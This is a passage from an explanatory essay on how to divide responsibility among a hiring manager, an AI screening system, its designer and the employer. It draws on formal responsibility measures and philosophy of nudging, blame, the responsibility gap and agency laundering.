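2. For someone who knows where the tick is, the entropy is 0.722 bits when it is beside A and 0.971 bits when it is beside B, an average of 0.846.
3. The human share is 0.846 / 0.971, or about 87%.

The system's share is only 13%, even though moving the tick changes support for A by 40 percentage points. If no manager reacts against the tick, it determines the choice of 40% of them. The 40 points measure how much the default changes the outcome, while the 13% measures how much knowing the default helps an observer guess one manager's choice. Smaller effects give very small shares. The 27-point average from the meta-analysis of defaults would give the system a share of about 5% if choices were evenly split overall. If the employer always ticked A, the human share would again be 100%, however strongly the tick influenced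 managers.

A different kind of measure counts the options a person loses. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) developed one for robots and vehicles that move among people, in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. When a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, the researchers compare the range of collision-free movements still open to the pedestrian with the range that would have been open if the robot had moved as social norms lead people to expect, for example by carrying straight on. The fraction lost is the robot's causal responsibility for the pedestrian's path.

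This measure, applied loosely to hiring, works in the case where entropy fails. If managers would normally see all eight applicants, a system that shows two has removed six of the eight options, or 75%, whether or not it always shows the same pair. But the result depends on what counts as normal. If managers would normally see a shortlist of four, the loss is 50%, and an employer can reduce it to zero by insisting that two is normal. The measure also counts all lost options equally, so removing six unqualified applicants counts as much as removing the six best. A default or a flattering description would score zero because it removes no options. An assessor would therefore need one measure for what the system removed and another for how it influenced the choice among the remaining options.

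For the second of these, the percentage-point shift from a randomised test is more informative than an entropy share. The test can also measure the filter's effect if some managers see all eight applicants and others see the usual two. Running it requires the power to change the page, which outside auditors often lack.

### Judging a single past decision

An average over many vacancies doesn't show who contributed what when a particular applicant was rejected. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes three measures of human responsibility for past decisions. The first is the same entropy ratio, calculated from records of repeated decisions. The other two apply to a single decision. One concerns the information behind it, and the other concerns the action the person took.

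The information measure compares three estimates of the same probability: one that uses only the system's output, one that uses only what the person observed, and one that combines them correctly. The closer the combined estimate is to the system's, the smaller the person's share. The person's share is D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, person)], where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

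Their numerical example is abstract, but it could describe a bank employee who checks payments for fraud. One payment in five is fraudulent, and the system flags this one. The flag alone puts the probability of fraud at 72%. The employee has seen strong evidence that the payment is genuine, which alone would put the probability at 1%. Combining the two gives 8%, which is much closer to the employee's estimate than to the system's (a distance of 0.16 against 0.58). The employee therefore supplied 79% of the information, even though the system is generally the better detector.

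The third measure scores how reasonable the action was. Suppose a correct decision earns 10 points, blocking a genuine payment loses 10 and approving a fraudulent one loses 20. With an 8% chance of fraud, the expected value is −8.4 for blocking and +7.6 for approving. The measure converts these values into a score on which the best action always gets 1, so approving scores 1 and blocking scores almost 0. The employee approves the payment, which turns out to be fraudulent. The decision was still entirely reasonable, since approving was the best action at these odds, even though it goes wrong 8% of the time.

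This separates a bad decision from bad luck, which the average share cannot do. The scores for inferior actions are less trustworthy because the formula uses exponentials, which makes them depend on the units of the payoffs. Dividing every payoff by ten would leave the dilemma the same but raise the score for blocking from almost 0 to about 0.2. The measures also take the person's available options as given. A manager can score 1 for choosing the better of two listed applicants even if the system filtered out a stronger one.

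Accounting for the missing applicant requires asking what would have happened otherwise. Chockler and Halpern do this in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations that show how each depends on the others, and then change some of the variables to see whether the outcome changes. If changing one party's action alone would have changed the outcome, that action has a degree of responsibility of 1. Otherwise the degree is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the action becomes decisive. An action that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

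The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

The same method works for the strong applicant with the career break. Suppose this applicant gets the job only under the following condition:

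Hired = manager prefers the applicant AND (first list includes the applicant OR manager asks for a second list)

Here the first list left the applicant out, and the manager didn't ask for a second list, which would have included the applicant. Someone else got the job. Assume first that the manager would have preferred the missing applicant. The applicant would then have been hired if the first list had included them, so the omission has a degree of 1. The applicant would also have been hired if the manager had asked for a second list, so the failure to ask has a degree of 1 too.

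Suppose instead that the manager would have preferred somebody else anyway. Adding the applicant to the first list would then change the outcome only if the manager's preference also changed, so N is 1 and the omission's degree falls to 1/2.

Under the first assumption, the two degrees add up to 2. They aren't shares of a fixed total, so the manager's degree of 1 doesn't reduce the system's. The degrees also depend on the equation. If the page offers no way to request a second list, that term disappears and the manager's failure to ask is no longer a cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no single right model, and considers this an advantage because the argument is then about which model describes the facts better. For hiring, it is hard to establish whom the manager would have chosen from the full list, because the records don't show it.

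Douer and Meyer rejected this approach for their own purpose because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, while a system designer wants to know the person's average contribution to future decisions. That objection matters much less for a complaint about one past decision.

### Why a share of the cause is not a share of the blame

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten, where one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

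Suppose the manager believed there was a 10% chance that a second list would include a better applicant. The degree of blame for not asking for one is then 0.1, even if such an applicant did exist and the degree of responsibility was 1. If colleagues had been warning that the system marked people down for career breaks, the manager should perhaps have put the chance at 60%, which would raise the blame to 0.6. Chockler and Halpern leave open whether to use what a person believed or what they should have believed, and note that lawyers argue about this.

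Even Chockler and Halpern's "degree of responsibility" is narrower than moral blame. They deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might be a better name. People's judgements of responsibility also don't follow causal contribution closely. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) point out in *Attributing Responsibility* that people sometimes hold an individual responsible even when that person's contribution made no relevant difference to the outcome.

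*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an alert in an Israeli cheese factory that tells an operator when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while leaving the control room to check an empty one costs 750. Even when the operator suspects a false alarm, the tank is empty 99.8% of the time. The cheapest policy is therefore always to obey the alert, which makes the human share of the decision zero.

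The researchers then gave five employees a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the other three largely agreed, partly because the operator could have consulted the supervisor in the case, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier. They had a point, since the calculation compared obeying the alert with a 15-minute inspection and left out the option of a quick call.

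A manager who approves every top-ranked applicant without reading the applications also has a human share of zero. The operator's policy of following a very reliable alert is sensible, whereas the manager may be failing to do the job. A low share can therefore count for or against the person, depending on what they knew, what they could have done and what their role required.

The system's share also needs interpreting. If the system supplied two of the three bits in a hiring decision, the formula doesn't show how much of that came from the designer, who defined the score, and how much from the employer, who decided that managers would see only two names.

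## Is the person who makes the final choice morally responsible for it?

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sets out two conditions that philosophers usually apply to decide whether a person is open to praise or blame, which the size of the person's causal share doesn't settle. The control condition is that the person acted with enough freedom. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition is that the person was sufficiently aware of what they were doing.

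Suppose again that the strongest applicant has a two-year career break and isn't one of the two named on the page. The manager approves the applicant whose name is ticked.

### Control and knowledge on the hiring page

On the most common account, a person has control if they could have done otherwise. The knowledge requirement is more complicated. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. Plausibly, John is to blame only if he is aware of four things: that he is starting a treadmill, what makes this wrong, that someone could get hurt, and that he could leave the button alone. Philosophers disagree about the last one. Neil Levy holds that people are to blame only if they believed they had alternatives. Carolina Sartorio argues that even someone who knows they have no alternative can be to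 blame, as long as knowing this doesn't affect their deliberation.

If the manager can open all eight applications with a click, they can choose anyone. They may not know that one of the other six applicants is better, but they know the six exist and can find out more about them. With enough time, they meet both conditions and are responsible for passing over the strongest applicant. A manager with twenty vacancies and one afternoon can open any of the 160 applications but doesn't have time to read them all, so they are in a weaker position.

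If an AI system shows a manager only two of eight applicants, the manager can choose either or refuse both. They can't choose an applicant the system left out, and they don't know whether that person is any good. They are responsible for preferring one listed applicant to the other, and possibly for accepting a list they had no way to check. But they did not reject the missing applicant in the same sense as a manager who had all eight applications and chose someone else.

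Now suppose the second applicant lacks a licence that the law requires for the job. The manager faces a pseudo-choice, in which the alternatives are so poor that only one option can reasonably be taken. The manager can still refuse both applicants, but then the post stays empty. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch counts narrowing a person's options among the standard offences against autonomy, alongside coercion and deception. In Enoch's example, an employer who wants a worker to stay makes sure the worker has no other options, which makes the decision to stay much less autonomous.

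Harry Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, suggests that a person can be responsible without having a real alternative. Black wants Jones to do something and will interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones does it without interference, and seems responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Critics ask how Black could know in advance what Jones would decide. If earlier causes had already settled the decision, people who think such causes rule out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If they hadn't, Jones may have been able to do otherwise. Frankfurt later said his main point was the difference between making an action unavoidable and bringing it about.

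That difference matters for the pseudo-choice. A manager who would have picked the first applicant from all eight is like Jones, since the lack of alternatives didn't affect the decision. But if the manager would have preferred one of the missing six, the filter helped cause the decision, and Frankfurt's example gives no reason to hold the manager fully responsible. The unsuitable second name also makes the manager appear, perhaps even to themselves, to have compared candidates when only one was suitable.

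### The case for full responsibility

Nobody forced the manager to approve the ticked name, and refusing would have been easy. On this view, the decision is entirely the manager's, regardless of how the page presented it. The manager might object that they never noticed the tick's influence and so couldn't resist it.

De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, reject the assumption behind this objection. They examine an argument with three premises:

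1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.

It would follow that a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent. De Marco and Douglas think the second premise is false. They imagine a company whose chief executive wants staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks and has the cafeteria put them at eye level. Jacob, an employee who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and takes it. He easily resists the nudge without knowing that the placement could influence him or that anyone intended it to.

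One objection is that Jacob felt no temptation, so he had nothing to resist. De Marco and Douglas therefore add Liliana, who also doesn't know about the nudge. She is tempted by the snack, reminds herself why she is on a diet and leaves it behind. Another objection is that resisting a nudge means intending to defy it, which requires knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas reply that even a very weak nudge that people override without effort would then count as hard to resist if it were hard to notice. It is hard to believe that this would make the nudge seriously wrong.

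De Marco and Douglas ask when nudging is permissible, not whom to blame, but their argument supports holding the manager responsible for following the tick. A manager who wants someone who can train new staff can choose the second name without thinking about defaults. The argument is less convincing for a manager with no firm criteria, since Jacob and Liliana both had a goal that conflicted with the nudge. It doesn't apply to the filter, because even a determined manager can't choose an applicant who isn't on the page, whereas Jacob could see the healthy food and take it.

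### The case for reduced responsibility

Other philosophers consider how a person reached a decision as well as whether they could have refused. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarises John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that responsibility requires a decision-making process that responds to reasons. A manager meets this requirement if they would have switched to the second applicant on learning that this person was better, but not if they would have approved any ticked name. If influences can weaken this response to reasons by degrees, they might also reduce responsibility by degrees.

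Enoch explains what a person may lose even when a nudge helps them. He distinguishes two values within autonomy, sovereignty (having the final say) and non-alienation (living by one's own deep commitments). He imagines a customer who keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by bacon, and a cafeteria owner who helps by placing the bacon away from eye level. Both values are intact, since the customer can still take the bacon and does keep kosher. But a good explanation of why the customer didn't take the bacon now has to mention the owner. Enoch argues that full autonomy requires people to live by their commitments *because* they had the final say, and the nudge breaks that connection. Similarly, a skilled archer who hits the target by a fluke hasn't fully achieved what archers aim for.

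The manager's case can have the same structure. Suppose they value training experience and approve the ticked applicant because of the tick, and that applicant happens to have the most training experience. The manager had the final say and the result fits their values, but it fits because they followed the tick.

Enoch treats the loss of autonomy as a matter of degree. A default that almost everybody keeps leaves people little autonomy, while a weak one leaves them more. Telling people about a nudge reduces the loss without removing it. The account depends on which facts belong in a good explanation, and Enoch accepts that this varies with context and that the details are disputed.

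Less autonomy doesn't always mean less responsibility, as two of Enoch's own examples suggest. A dieter who gives in to a dessert acts against a deep commitment, and so isn't fully autonomous, but most people would still hold the dieter responsible for eating it. Enoch also thinks that the customer would lose little or no autonomy if the owner had moved the bacon for some unrelated reason, even though the effect on the customer would be the same. It is hard to see how a designer's intentions could change the manager's responsibility in this way, since they don't affect what the manager knew or could do.

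Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, questions whether nudges bypass reasoning. On Parmer's account, a nudge works through a person's tendency to use a heuristic, a simple rule that takes only a few considerations into account. Examples are taking the first option that is good enough and doing nothing if one lacks the information for an informed choice. People who follow such a rule can still be reasoning well if it suits the situation and they can drop it when they see a reason to. Keeping a default, for example, is sensible when an expert chose it as a recommendation, but not when it serves somebody else's interests. This defence fails if people usually follow a nudge even when they see a reason not to, and Parmer admits that, as far as he knows, nobody has directly tested whether they do.

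Parmer also describes a grocer who puts high-profit snacks by the entrance, knowing that many customers will take the first satisfactory one. Better snacks are near the tills at a similar price. The customers reason well and still end up with worse snacks, as the grocer planned. Parmer considers this manipulation, although it relies on the customers' reasoning instead of bypassing it.

If only influences that bypass reasoning reduced responsibility, the grocer's customers would be fully responsible for the result. A manager who chooses sensibly from a badly filtered list is in a similar position. Their best excuse is that they didn't know enough, which has little to do with how well they reasoned.

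### Criteria that the manager never judged

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, imagines a recruiter called Susan who uses an AI tool to rank applicants. Without it, Susan would look for team spirit and a good work ethic, be wary of workaholics and try to balance the sexes. These judgements would make the decision hers. She understands roughly how the tool works, but not exactly how it weighs experience against education or accounts for diversity.

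Zeiser argues that a decision belongs to a person to the extent that it reflects their own value judgements. The tool contains value judgements that strongly influence the result, and Susan hasn't endorsed them because she doesn't know what they are. Zeiser concludes that the decision is less hers than if she had understood and endorsed them. This would be true even if her values happened to match the tool's. It would also be true if the tool were more accurate, because its facts can all be right while its value judgements differ from its user's.

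Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, makes a related argument about a system that predicts which applicants will become "high performers". The recruiter can override it at any time, and the firm can name the recruiter as the person who signed off. But the recruiter never considered whether the firm should be looking for "high performers" as its old hiring records define them. Walton, who runs an AI company, calls this an answerability gap. The recruiter is easy to identify as the source of the decision but never made the judgement they would have to defend.

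This describes the manager's position better than simply calling them responsible or not responsible. The manager can explain why they preferred the first name to the second, but not why the system removed the other six. They may still be accountable for both the choice and the removals.

The argument could apply too widely, though, because employees regularly apply criteria that somebody else chose, and doctors rely on studies whose methods they haven't checked. Zeiser accepts that people have to rely on others' judgements, and suggests that ownership of a decision comes in degrees. A recruiter who applies a written company policy can at least read it, object to it or endorse it, whereas Susan can't do this with weights she can't see.

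Zeiser notes that a person who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify a decision and still deserve blame for negligence. The recruiter who knows that the criteria are hidden and could matter a great deal has a reason to ask about them.

### When ignorance is itself blameworthy

If John thought the button was a light switch, most philosophers would excuse him only if he wasn't to blame for the mistake. He might be to blame if he had thrown away the gym's instructions or ignored a warning sign. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", because it leaves the person unaware that what they do later is wrong. A manager might similarly skip a training session on what the score measures, or dismiss colleagues' warnings that the system marks people down for career breaks.

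This idea leads to a regress. If blame always requires awareness, the manager is to blame for skipping the session only if they knew that skipping it was wrong. If they didn't know, they are to blame only if they are also to blame for their ignorance, which requires an even earlier act. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen conclude that all blame must trace back to something a person did while believing that it was wrong, all things considered. Few people who skip training believe this, so most managers who skip it would escape blame.

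Most philosophers find this too lenient, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four kinds of reply:

- **Weaker awareness.** A person doesn't need to be certain or to have the matter consciously in mind. Alexander Guerrero argues that somebody who suspects an act may be wrong and does it anyway can be to blame.
- **Bad habits of thought.** William FitzPatrick argues that ignorance is blameworthy if it comes from faults such as arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity, even if the person doesn't recognise them as faults. Levy replies that we can't reasonably expect people to correct a fault when they see no reason to.
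- **Lack of concern.** A manager who knows that the system rejects people who took time off to care for a relative, and sees nothing wrong with it, shows too little regard for those people. On this view, failing to see that it is wrong is no excuse.
- **Could have known.** George Sher describes a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school distracts her for hours and she forgets the dog. She meant no harm, but Sher holds her responsible because she should and could have remembered.

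A manager who hears the warnings about career breaks, suspects they are true and ignores them out of laziness is to blame on the first, second and fourth of these views. A conscientious manager who never wondered about the other six is a harder case. On Sher's approach, this manager could still be to blame if the evidence was easy to find. But if the employer kept the criteria secret and nobody had complained, the manager would probably be excused even on that approach, because they couldn't reasonably have known.

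### Relying on a system that knows more

Epistemic dependence means relying on another party for knowledge that one cannot check. It is often reasonable, because refusing to rely on anyone would leave most people badly informed. Parmer gives the rule "believe what a relevant expert says" as an example of good reasoning, provided people know when to drop it. For example, if an expert on smoking says that cigarettes don't cause lung cancer, a listener who has reason to think a cigarette manufacturer pays the expert's salary should not take the expert's word for it.

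*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies a similar rule to AI systems. A person should accept a system's advice by default only where the system has proved reliable, and should override it on evidence that it is wrong or working outside its field. The person keeps the final responsibility for noticing such evidence. In hiring, the system must also have proved reliable at the right task, because a system that accurately predicts who will stay for two years may still predict poorly who would do the job best.

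A system's good track record can excuse the manager for relying on it when a case goes wrong, since even a reliable system makes some mistakes. But an overall record can hide a weakness in the type of case at issue. Suppose a system has assessed 1,000 applicants and got 950 right. If 60 of the applicants had career breaks and the system got 30 of those wrong, it was right about only half of them, compared with about 98% of the others. The manager can justifiably trust the system about applicants without career breaks, but is excused for a mistake about those with them only if the manager had no reason to suspect the difference. A record that covers only the people an employer hired may not reveal this kind of error.

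A good record also makes people less likely to check. Walton argues that the same reliability that makes it rational to defer to a system also makes checking feel less necessary. A manager might test the system carefully at first but, after a hundred good lists, approve the next one without reading it. The earlier lists give the manager reason to trust the system, but they don't excuse the manager for missing an obvious error in the new one.

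A bad result may not add to the blame for a wrong decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman holds that the decision's consequences, even foreseen ones, don't make a person any more blameworthy. On this view, two managers who approve lists without reading them are equally to blame, even if only one list left out an outstanding applicant.

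A person's role also affects what they should check. A patient with a suspicious mole usually can't judge a diagnosis and has good reason to trust a doctor, but can ask questions and say which risks they will accept. Doctors shape this choice too. Parmer describes a surgeon who can say either that four in five patients are free of cancer for at least five years after an operation, or that one in five still has cancer. A patient who agrees after hearing the first version does nothing wrong by trusting the surgeon.

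A doctor who follows an AI system's classification of the mole also relies on a source that may be more accurate than they are. But the doctor is deciding about someone else's health, has the training to notice some errors, and took on the job of noticing them. The patient's trust is reasonable partly because they assume the doctor has checked for errors. A doctor who simply passes on the system's output has not made that check, even though the patient is relying on it.

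The doctor can't always get reasons from the system as a patient can from a doctor. Zeiser discusses a tool that recommends breast cancer treatments by predicting what other doctors would have chosen. Its scores don't explain what makes a treatment right for a particular patient. Image tools can highlight the area that influenced a result, but the doctor still has to work out whether that area was a good reason for it. According to Zeiser, Bleher and Braun argue in *Diffused responsibility* (2022) that medical systems challenge the usual idea of individual responsibility when no user can meaningfully examine them.

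We can reasonably expect a doctor who uses a diagnostic AI system to know which patients it has proved reliable for, to notice when a result conflicts with other evidence, and to leave room for the patient's own values. If the system flags a mole as possibly cancerous, for example, the doctor and the patient still have to choose between removing it, watching it and leaving it alone. The doctor doesn't have to redo the system's analysis, which could be impossible and might make the diagnosis worse.

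The hiring manager is more like the doctor than the patient, because the decision affects other people and judging applicants is part of the job. But an employer that hides both the criteria and the other six applicants keeps the manager from doing that job properly. *Don't blame me* (2026) argues that people who oversee AI systems need a meaningful choice and the ability to prevent bad outcomes, and that clear limits on their responsibility help keep them from becoming scapegoats. It is fair to blame a manager in this position for ignoring a warning or approving someone plainly unsuitable, but not for failing to find an applicant whom the employer's system had hidden.

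## What are the designers and deployers of the system responsible for?

The designer and the employer are the obvious parties to ask about the six applicants the manager never saw. However, nobody at either organisation reviewed and rejected the applicant with the career break, and some philosophers argue that certain systems leave nobody responsible for such a result.

### The responsibility gap

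In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that it is wrong to hold people responsible for behaviour they can neither predict nor control. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. But a learning machine can change its own rules while it is running, so even its manufacturer can't predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

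Matthias gives the examples of a lift that adapts to how people use a building and one day leaves an executive stranded, and a toy that injures a child while learning to move around a new home. A hiring system could behave similarly if it kept learning from managers' approvals. If managers happened to turn down several applicants with career breaks, the system might stop listing such people, even though no programmer wrote that rule and nobody at the employer asked for it.

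Mills and Sætra accept that nobody may be able to explain what a system like this did. They argue that people are still responsible because they program the system, choose where and when to use it, set its objective, decide which parts of the choice architecture it may change, and shape the data it learns from. In the hiring case, the designer decided that the system should learn from approvals, and the employer decided that it should control the list. People could be distant from the results of their decisions before AI too, as when somebody hangs a poster in a cafeteria and doesn't meet the customers who read it.

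This is convincing about the set-up but less so about each list, since a person can choose an objective carefully and still be unable to foresee a particular outcome. But the designer could foresee that a system trained on approvals would pick up the prejudices behind them. Rubel, Castro and Pham argue similarly in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that a manufacturer that sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler is responsible for that decision, however unpredictable the toy's movements were.

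In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps. The first is the culpability gap Matthias had described, in which nobody deserves blame for the harm. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own decisions to one another, as when the manager can't tell a colleague why only two names appeared. A public accountability gap arises when a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens. An active responsibility gap arises when designers and users don't know what they should do to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. These gaps need different remedies. Appointing someone to test the system helps close the active responsibility gap, but doesn't help the manager explain last week's list.

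Other philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover new technologies. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* is more optimistic than Matthias, and challenges those who believe in such gaps to say when they occur and why they matter.

Loi and Spielkamp (2021) argue in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* that responsibility is hard to assign because of delegation in general, not machine learning. They imagine a personnel employee who uses software that rates applicants from their CVs. The employee is poorly trained, short of time, and unaware that the software is unsuitable for some of the posts. Management encourages everyone to use the software. It is hard to say who is responsible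 because many people contributed a little, and it would be just as hard if the software followed fixed rules.

For hiring systems, Loi and Spielkamp's diagnosis seems the better one. A true culpability gap exists only if the designer, the employer and the manager have all taken reasonable care. Much more often, each of them has probably left the checking to somebody else.

### Agency laundering

Organisations can also make it look as if nobody is responsible. Rubel and colleagues imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she appoints a committee whose members she knows will vote for abolition. When people complain, she says the committee made the decision.

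Rubel and colleagues call this "agency laundering", because a money launderer similarly mixes illegal cash with honest income to hide where it came from. A party launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It gives a process, a person or another entity a causal part in those decisions.
3. It presents that process or person, openly or by implication, as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
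4. It thereby obscures how much it contributed itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

The wrong is keeping people from getting reasons they are entitled to. If the head had appointed the committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she would not have laundered anything, even if she could predict the vote. She would only have to explain why she set up the committee, and she could do so honestly.

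Their main example is Facebook's advertising system. In 2017 journalists at the news organisation ProPublica found that they could aim an advertisement at an openly antisemitic category of just over 2,200 users. The software flagged this audience as too small and suggested adding other categories, such as "Second Amendment" (the US constitutional right to bear arms). Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. An algorithm had built the categories from what users wrote in their profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company had "never intended or anticipated" this use.

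Rubel and colleagues believe her but still argue that Facebook met all five conditions. It ran the platform and let an algorithm create the categories and suggest more. By selling those categories without human review, it implied that they were relevant and appropriate. Attention then turned to the algorithm and away from Facebook's choice to save labour by not checking the categories, a decision the company didn't adequately explain. The advertisers and users who behaved badly are also responsible, but that doesn't reduce what Facebook had to explain.

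The fifth condition is the hardest to apply, because people can disagree about how much explanation is adequate. Facebook explained how the categories arose and promised to deal with them. Rubel and colleagues argue that the promise shows the problem was within Facebook's control.

Not every attempt to influence a choice counts as laundering. Uber's app encourages drivers to accept another passenger by reminding them that they are close to their earnings goal. Rubel and colleagues don't consider this laundering, because Uber is open about why it does this. They do object to its forecasts of "surge" prices, the higher fares that apply when passengers outnumber drivers. A forecast draws drivers to an area, and their arrival makes the higher fare less likely. Yet Uber's chief executive at the time said the market set the price.

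An employer would launder its agency if it told the applicant with the career break only that "an objective system assessed all applications". It could avoid this by saying that it chose to screen for unbroken experience and shows managers two names to save time. The applicant may think those reasons are bad, but can challenge them. A company can even launder its agency by appealing to the responsibility gap. Rubel and colleagues give the example of a toy manufacturer that blames an injury on opaque machine learning when it needs to explain its own decision to sell the toy.

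### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Much of the public discussion centred on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points out that long reliance on automation can leave pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

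Doctors have begun to make the same complaint. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the American Medical Association's (AMA) argument that nobody should expect doctors to prevent clinical AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The AMA has an interest in saying this because it represents doctors, but its point about control is sound.

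In agency laundering, a responsible party hides its own contribution, whereas a moral crumple zone is a person who takes too much of the blame. Either can occur without the other. An employer that says "the algorithm decided" may be laundering its agency without shifting blame onto any particular person. An applicant may blame a manager just for signing the rejection letter, even if the employer has been completely open about its own role.

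A single "approve" button can produce both, because the go-between in the second condition can be a person. The employer could announce that an experienced manager approved every appointment. This would be true and would suggest independent judgement, but it would leave out the employer's decision to show that manager only two names. The employer would be hiding its own part behind the manager, who would become the crumple zone. The employer could also describe the system as objective when applicants complain and stress the human decision when a regulator asks. If managers could see all eight applications and had time to read them, the same announcement would be fair.

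### Nudges that assign responsibility

The button may also change what the manager is responsible for. In *Nudges and other moral technologies in the context of power*, Alfano and Robichaud distinguish backward-looking responsibility for what has happened from forward-looking responsibility for making sure something happens. People can take on forward-looking responsibility, or others can assign it to them.

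Alfano and Robichaud argue that many nudges tacitly assign responsibility. When a company enrols its staff in a pension by default, those who stay in the scheme become responsible for looking after their savings. They accept this responsibility by going along with the default, sometimes without noticing, and can reject it later by leaving. Such assignments can help people, but they can also give them more responsibility than they can reasonably manage.

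A manager who clicks "approve" on the hiring page accepts the task of choosing. They may also end up with the task of making sure the list was sound, which would otherwise have been the personnel department's. Each click makes this arrangement look more normal to everyone, including the manager.

Alfano and Robichaud add that assigning responsibility is legitimate only if the party doing it has the power to do so. They suggest that the case for this power is strong when a nudge helps people meet obligations to others, and weaker when it only produces some benefit for society. The people affected can also grant this power. In 2010 the Swiss municipality of St. Gallen voted for greener energy, and its utility then made a slightly more expensive green mix the default. If the residents had voted against greener energy, the same default would have assigned them a responsibility they had refused.

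An employer can ask a manager to compare applicants, but it can't make the manager responsible for a hidden shortlist just by placing a button under it. The weak point in Alfano and Robichaud's account is how little it takes to accept a responsibility. A click may mean only "I prefer this one of the two". The less a person understands about what they are accepting, the less reasonable it is to hold them to it. Alfano and Robichaud recommend that communities periodically review who is responsible for what. A manager could start such a review by writing beside the approval that they chose between two names and didn't check how the system had selected them.

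### A default that nobody intended

Suppose the designer has the system tick whichever name managers are most likely to approve. After a year, the system almost never ticks anyone who has taken a career break. The designer didn't intend this, so its responsibility has to be based on something else, such as what it could have foreseen or how it benefited.

Designers are more to blame if they intended the harm, for example if they set out to exclude people who had cared for a sick relative. But responsibility can't require intention. If it did, designers could avoid responsibility by letting the system learn its defaults from data instead of choosing them, and they would have a reason not to check the results.

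Foreseeability is a better test. Rubel and colleagues ask whether a party could have learned of a problem under reasonable conditions, not only whether it knew. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a commercial algorithm used in American healthcare to select patients for additional care. The algorithm used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm too often passed over Black patients who needed help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found this by auditing the records of 49,618 patients.

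Even if nobody wanted that result, somebody chose cost as the measure and could have checked whether it meant the same thing for both groups. The hiring system's designer could similarly compare how often applicants with and without career breaks get the tick. The designer can't test for every possible error, but career breaks are an obvious thing to check in a system that scores work histories. Once the designer has heard about the pattern, it can no longer call the effect unforeseen.

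Benefiting from a system isn't enough to make someone blameworthy, since the applicant who got the job also gained from the filter and did nothing wrong. But a company that saves money by leaving out human review can fairly be expected to spend some of the savings on testing and correcting mistakes. Facebook was in a similar position because it profited from selling narrowly targeted advertisements without paying people to check the categories.

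Even a careful designer may miss something. Nyholm and Lang, writing about opaque AI in healthcare, argue that the parties involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harm even where they are not strictly to blame. For the hiring system's designer, this would mean correcting the default, telling every employer that uses the system, and helping them find the applicants the default affected. But because this responsibility is voluntary, the company best able to help can decline it.

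### Dividing the duties between designer and employer

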